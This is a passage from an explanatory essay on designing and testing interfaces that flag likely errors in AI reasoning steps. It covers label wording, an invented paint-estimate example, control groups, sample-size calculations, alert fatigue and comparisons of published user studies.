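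In the headline experiments, labelling true headlines as well as false ones stopped the unlabelled ones from gaining credibility. By analogy, an interface could mark the steps it has verified as well as flagging the uncertain ones, so that readers would know an unmarked step had been neither verified nor flagged. This would be honest only for checks that software can do reliably, such as redoing a multiplication. The label should also name the check, as in "Multiplication correct", because a reader could take a green tick to mean that multiplying was the right thing to do.

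It would also help to state how many errors the flags miss, using a figure from tests on similar material. "This system flags about 7 in 10 wrong steps" gives readers a reason to keep looking for errors, whereas readers soon stop noticing a standard warning on every page that AI can make mistakes. Steps missing from the reasoning need a separate sentence. All of this wording is untested, and readers may well learn to skip it.

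### One flagged solution

In this invented example, someone asks an AI how much white paint to buy for a room. They give the measurements and mention that the walls are dark blue.

> 1. The walls are 18 m long in total and 2.5 m high, so their area is 45 m². *(Multiplication correct.)*
> 2. The door and window take up 5 m², which leaves 40 m². *(Subtraction correct.)*
> 3. A litre of this paint covers 10 m², so one coat takes 4 litres. *(Division correct.)*
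> 4. One coat is enough.
>    ⚠ *The instructions on the tin call for two coats over dark colours unless you have primed the wall. Have you primed it? If not, you need 8 litres.*
> 5. Therefore, buy 4 litres.
>
> *This system flags about 7 in 10 wrong steps. It hasn't checked your measurements or looked for anything the solution leaves out.*

A mistake here would mean a second trip to the shop, so L is about an hour. If the system estimates a 30% chance that step 4 is wrong, and g is 40 points, flagging it saves about seven minutes on average, and the check takes less than one. Flagging the coverage figure in step 3, which has a 2% chance of error, would save only half a minute, so it gets no flag. Step 5 is wrong whenever step 4 is, but a second flag there would only send the reader back to the same question. That question is left to the reader because the system can read the tin's instructions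 but has no information about whether the wall has been primed.

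## How should flags be tested?

The most informative test would randomly assign people to read the same AI solutions with different flags or none, then count both the errors they catch and the correct steps they reject. It would need about 150 readers per group, mainly because complacency shows in how readers handle errors the system doesn't flag, and each reader would see only a few of those. It should also run for several weeks, so that readers have time to get tired of false flags.

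### Five versions of the same solutions

Suppose each reader checks solutions with 500 steps in total, ten of them wrong. The 2% base rate and the flagging system are the same as in the first section, so the system flags seven of the ten wrong steps and 49 of the 490 correct ones. Researchers randomly assign each reader to one of five groups.

| Group | Flags on wrong steps | Flags on correct steps |
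|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 0 |
| System's flags | 7 | 49 |
| Random flags | about 1 | about 55 |
| Oracle flags | 7 | 0 |
| No flags, but an instruction to check every step | 0 | 0 |

The group with no flags provides d, the catch rate on a plain page. Comparing this group with the one that sees the system's flags shows whether the flags help, but not why.

Testing random flags shows how much of the effect comes from having any marks on the page. If readers catch more errors with random flags than with no flags, the marks may be making them more careful or more suspicious. Only the difference in results between random flags and the system's flags shows the value of putting flags in the right places.

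Lai and Tan (2018) tested random highlights in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine and showed them a model's verdict. People accepted 78.7% of the verdicts when the display highlighted the words that mattered most to the model, and 73.4% when it highlighted random words. Both figures were significantly higher than with the verdict alone, so most of the apparent benefit of an explanation could have been a placebo effect. However, those highlights were meant to explain a verdict, and random warnings might instead make people less trusting.

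Oracle flags usually mark every error. In this experiment, they would be more useful if they marked only the seven errors that the system flags. Both groups would then see flags on the same errors, so any difference between the groups would come from the system's 49 false flags. Leaving three errors unflagged would also show whether readers become more complacent when every flag they see is right.

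The test includes the instruction because it takes almost no effort to add. If one sentence at the top of the page works as well as the flags, nobody needs to build a flagging system. Readers who follow the instruction will probably take longer, so the researchers should also compare how many errors each group catches per hour.

All three groups with flags should get the same explanation of what a flag means, because the explanation itself can affect how people use the flags. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people followed the model more when they were told that it was 50% accurate than when they were told nothing, even though 50% is no better than a coin toss. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of the effect. Readers with random flags can't be told during the experiment that their flags are random, so the researchers should tell them afterwards.

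### Choosing the errors

Most of the errors in a test should be ones that AI models actually made. Planted errors may be easier for readers to notice, as the school maths experiments suggested. They may also be easier for the system to flag, because a model can assign a low probability to a mistake it wouldn't have made itself. In the translation experiment by Sarti and colleagues, the uncertainty highlights covered all 13 planted errors, but only 37% of the text that Italian translators changed when they worked without highlights, and 31% for Dutch. The comparison is rough because many of those changes may have been matters of taste, but a test with only planted errors could make a flagging system look much better than it is.

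Natural errors take a lot of work to collect. If 2% of steps contain an error, experts would have to label about 5,000 steps to find 100 errors. At least two experts should label each solution. Because experts often place the same error one line apart, the scoring should also accept a flag on a neighbouring step.

Planted errors are still useful for ensuring that the test includes enough omissions. Missing steps are one of the nine kinds of error in the collection that Zhou and colleagues used. Before the experiment, the researchers need to decide what counts as flagging an omission. It seems reasonable to count a flag on the line just after the gap.

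The AI in a test should make errors about as often as the system people will use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, where they earned 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The bids didn't measure how carefully people would check the tool's work, but readers who have just seen half of an AI's answers fail probably won't read the next one as they normally would.

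A realistic base rate of errors makes the experiment long. The students in Zhou's study spent about 65 seconds on each plain solution of four to seven steps, so 500 steps of school maths would take about an hour and 40 minutes. Splitting the reading into several sessions would be better than shortening it by adding errors.

Experiments should also set readers' penalties for missed errors and false objections to roughly match how serious each mistake is in the setting where people will use the flags. If an experiment charges the same for both, readers have no reason to be as cautious as someone checking a drug dose.

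### What to measure

Readers should have a reason to read the solution other than looking for errors. For example, they could decide whether to use its answer, with a button beside each line for reporting a problem and another between lines for reporting a missing step. The researchers would then record:

- **Catch rates:** the share of errors that readers report, calculated separately for the seven errors that the system flags and the three that it doesn't. Every group needs both figures, including those that see no flags, so that the comparison is always between the same errors.
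- **False alarms:** the share of correct steps that readers report, again separately for steps the system flags and steps it doesn't.
- **Sensitivity and response bias:** d-prime and the criterion, calculated from the catch rates and false alarms.
- **Time:** how long readers take overall and on each step. A tight time limit could hide differences, as it may have done for the programmers.
- **Checking:** whether readers use a calculator, open a source or go back to an earlier step.
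- **Final decision:** whether readers use the answer. Someone who finds a harmless slip may be right to use it anyway, and someone who overlooks an error may still reject the answer for another reason.

When a reader reports a step, it helps to ask what is wrong with it. Lim and colleagues gave people five kinds of error to choose from, including three they had never planted, to help distinguish those who had found the mistake from those who were only suspicious of the line.

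### Why trust, preference and agreement aren't enough

Asking people whether they trust an AI system is much easier than scoring errors, but trust may mostly reflect whether they like its conclusion. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral judgements, trust correlated more strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82) than with reporting an error (−0.45). A survey about trust would also have missed the effect of confident wording, which lowered error reports but hardly changed trust.

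Measuring trust can also miss a change in how much people check. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a score on each part of an answer opened fewer links than people who saw plain text. The main analysis found no significant difference in the two groups' confidence in the AI, and a second analysis in the same paper reversed which group was more confident.

Preference can mislead too, as it did with the solution formats that Lim's participants liked best.

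Agreement with the AI is good only when the AI is right, so the overall rate of agreement can rise without any improvement in people's judgement, as it did when Villavicencio's participants saw shaded words. Agreement is a useful measure only if researchers report it separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

### Did the flag find an error or just prompt an edit?

If people often change highlighted text, the text may have had a real problem, or the highlight may have prompted them to change something that was fine. To separate these possibilities, Sarti and colleagues compared the edits of translators who saw the highlights with edits to the same text by translators who saw none. The table shows how much of the highlighted text each group changed.

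| Highlights | Italian, visible | Italian, laid over | Dutch, visible | Dutch, laid over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| Detector | 28% | 14% | 24% | 28% |
| Consensus of other translators | 37% | 18% | 26% | 28% |
| Random | | 6% | | 16% |

In Italian, translators changed 25% of the text marked by uncertainty highlights when they could see the marks and 11% when they couldn't. The marks may therefore have caused more than half of the changes to marked text. But 11% is nearly twice the figure for random highlights, so the marks tended to fall on text that translators wanted to change anyway.

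In Dutch, the shares were slightly higher when translators couldn't see the marks, so there is no sign that the marks prompted extra edits. With so few translators, some of the difference between Italian and Dutch could come from individual habits. Without highlights, the Italian translators changed only 5% of the text, while the Dutch translators changed 14%.

The overlay can't show whether the extra edits were improvements. A flag that leads someone to fix an error they would have missed also prompts an edit, and that is what flags are for. An experiment on reasoning steps can answer this question because the researchers know which steps are wrong. Suppose it produced these results:

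| Steps that the system flags | Reported with no flags visible | Reported with flags visible |
|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong steps | 50% | 70% |
| 49 correct steps | 2% | 6% |

On average, each reader with flags would catch 1.4 more errors and make about two more false objections. Their d-prime on these steps would be 2.1 with or without flags, so the flags would have made them more willing to object to a flagged step without improving their judgment of it.

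Flags could still be useful if they only made readers more suspicious of the flagged steps, because those steps are more likely to be wrong. If readers treated the unflagged steps as before, catching half of the errors and objecting to 2% of the correct steps, their d-prime over all 500 steps would rise from 2.1 to 2.3. If the flags were placed at random and made readers just as suspicious of the flagged steps, d-prime would barely change.

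### How many readers

Suppose readers catch 50% of errors without flags, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60%. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. If every judgement were independent, the number needed in each group would be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Each judgement is one reader's response to one wrong step.

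Judgements by the same reader aren't independent, because a careful reader will tend to catch most errors and a careless one few. If each reader sees m errors and the correlation between their judgements is ρ, the number of readers needed is

384 × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) / m

With ten errors per reader and a correlation of 0.1, detecting a ten-point difference takes about 73 readers per group. A test for complacency needs about 154 because it can use only the three errors that the system doesn't flag. For that test to detect a five-point difference, it would need about 625 readers per group.

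Showing each reader more errors helps only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.1, each group would need at least 38 readers, however many errors they saw. A higher correlation would require more readers. At 0.2, which Villavicencio and colleagues assumed, the test would need about 108 readers per group for all ten errors and 179 for the three unflagged ones.

Villavicencio and colleagues planned their experiment to detect a doubling of the odds, such as a rise from 50% to 67%. They had 48 people per display, each judging four wrong answers. By the formula above, that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 points in how often people rejected wrong answers, so they would probably have missed a ten-point improvement.

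A test of flags needs many different errors, because flags will help more with some errors than others. If the benefit varies across errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment with 13 errors estimates the average benefit with a standard error of about four points, no matter how many people take part. With 100 errors, the standard error is 1.5 points. Each reader needs to see only ten of the 100, as long as every error appears equally often in every group.

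A study with five groups of 154 would need 770 readers. At the $12 an hour that Villavicencio and colleagues paid, one session of an hour and 40 minutes would cost about $15,400. Expert readers would cost far more. The study would also need extra recruits, since Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of their 275 for failing screening or attention checks.

A company that only wants to know whether its flags are worth using could save money by keeping only three groups: no flags, its own flags and the plain instruction. The other two groups are more useful for understanding why flags work or fail.

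### Testing over weeks

One session can't show how readers respond after they have seen many false flags. Each reader should therefore keep the same display for several weeks and check new solutions in each session. Switching readers between displays would require fewer of them but, as with the colonoscopy boxes, could make the flags look better than they are.

All participants could start with a session without flags. Sarti and colleagues used a trial run to rank translators by speed, then spread the faster and slower ones across the displays. Researchers testing step flags could do the same with the share of errors each participant catches, so that the groups start out more alike.

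To measure alert fatigue, the researchers can compare early and late sessions:

fatigue from flags = (fall in catch rate with flags) − (fall in catch rate without flags)

A test should measure how far the rate of catching errors falls over several weeks among readers who see flags, then subtract the fall among readers with plain pages. The subtraction removes the effect of ordinary boredom, which affects both groups. Both groups' rates should cover only the errors that the system flags. Different readers should see the same errors in different weeks, so that a run of hard errors at the end isn't mistaken for fatigue. If the judgements are independent, detecting a ten-point effect this way takes about four times as many judgements as comparing two groups once.

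The next test is to change the model that writes the solutions. If a better model made five errors in 500 steps instead of ten, and the flagging system worked as before, flag precision would fall from 12.5% to about 6.6%. The remaining errors might also be harder to flag, which would lower recall. To see whether a notice is enough to make people adjust, the researchers could tell half of the readers about the change and compare how well the two halves catch unflagged errors.

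Finally, the researchers should remove the flags and tell only some of the readers. If the readers who were told caught fewer errors than people who had never had flags, they would probably have lost some skill or the habit of checking. For the other readers, the flags would stop appearing without notice, as if the system had failed. A larger drop in errors caught by this group would suggest that they took the absence of flags as a sign that the steps were correct.

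Sarti and colleagues ended their experiment with a stage without highlights and compared each translator's speed with and without them. Two-thirds of the translators who had used highlights were slower with them on medical texts, by up to a factor of two, but two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts. The final stage contained no planted errors, so it can't show whether translators had become worse at noticing serious mistakes.

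### How existing experiments compare

The table covers three experiments with highlights and three on how well people catch errors in unflagged reasoning.

| Experiment | Marks tested | Source of errors | Readers per group | Counted false alarms | Scored the error's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Three kinds of confidence score | AI model | 48 | Yes | No |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Low-probability and near-oracle | AI model | 30, who used every display | Not directly | Yes, through edits |
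| Sarti and colleagues | Two automatic kinds and near-oracle | AI model and planted | 6 | Not directly | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | None | Planted | about 31 | On one solution per reader | Yes |
| Lim and colleagues | None | Planted | 50, who saw every format | Yes | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | None | Planted | about 200 per error type | Yes | No |

None of the six studies showed readers random flags or tested a plain instruction to check every step. Sarti's experiment was the most realistic but had by far the fewest people per display. Park's had many people, but each judged only one piece of reasoning, so it couldn't have measured fatigue.

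Chen and colleagues used more relevant material, long reasoning traces. Their interface marks suspected errors and shows which steps depend on them. They evaluated it with two case studies and interviews with 16 people. Interviews are good for finding out what confuses readers, but measuring how many errors the flags help them catch, or cause them to miss, requires a scored comparison with plain text.
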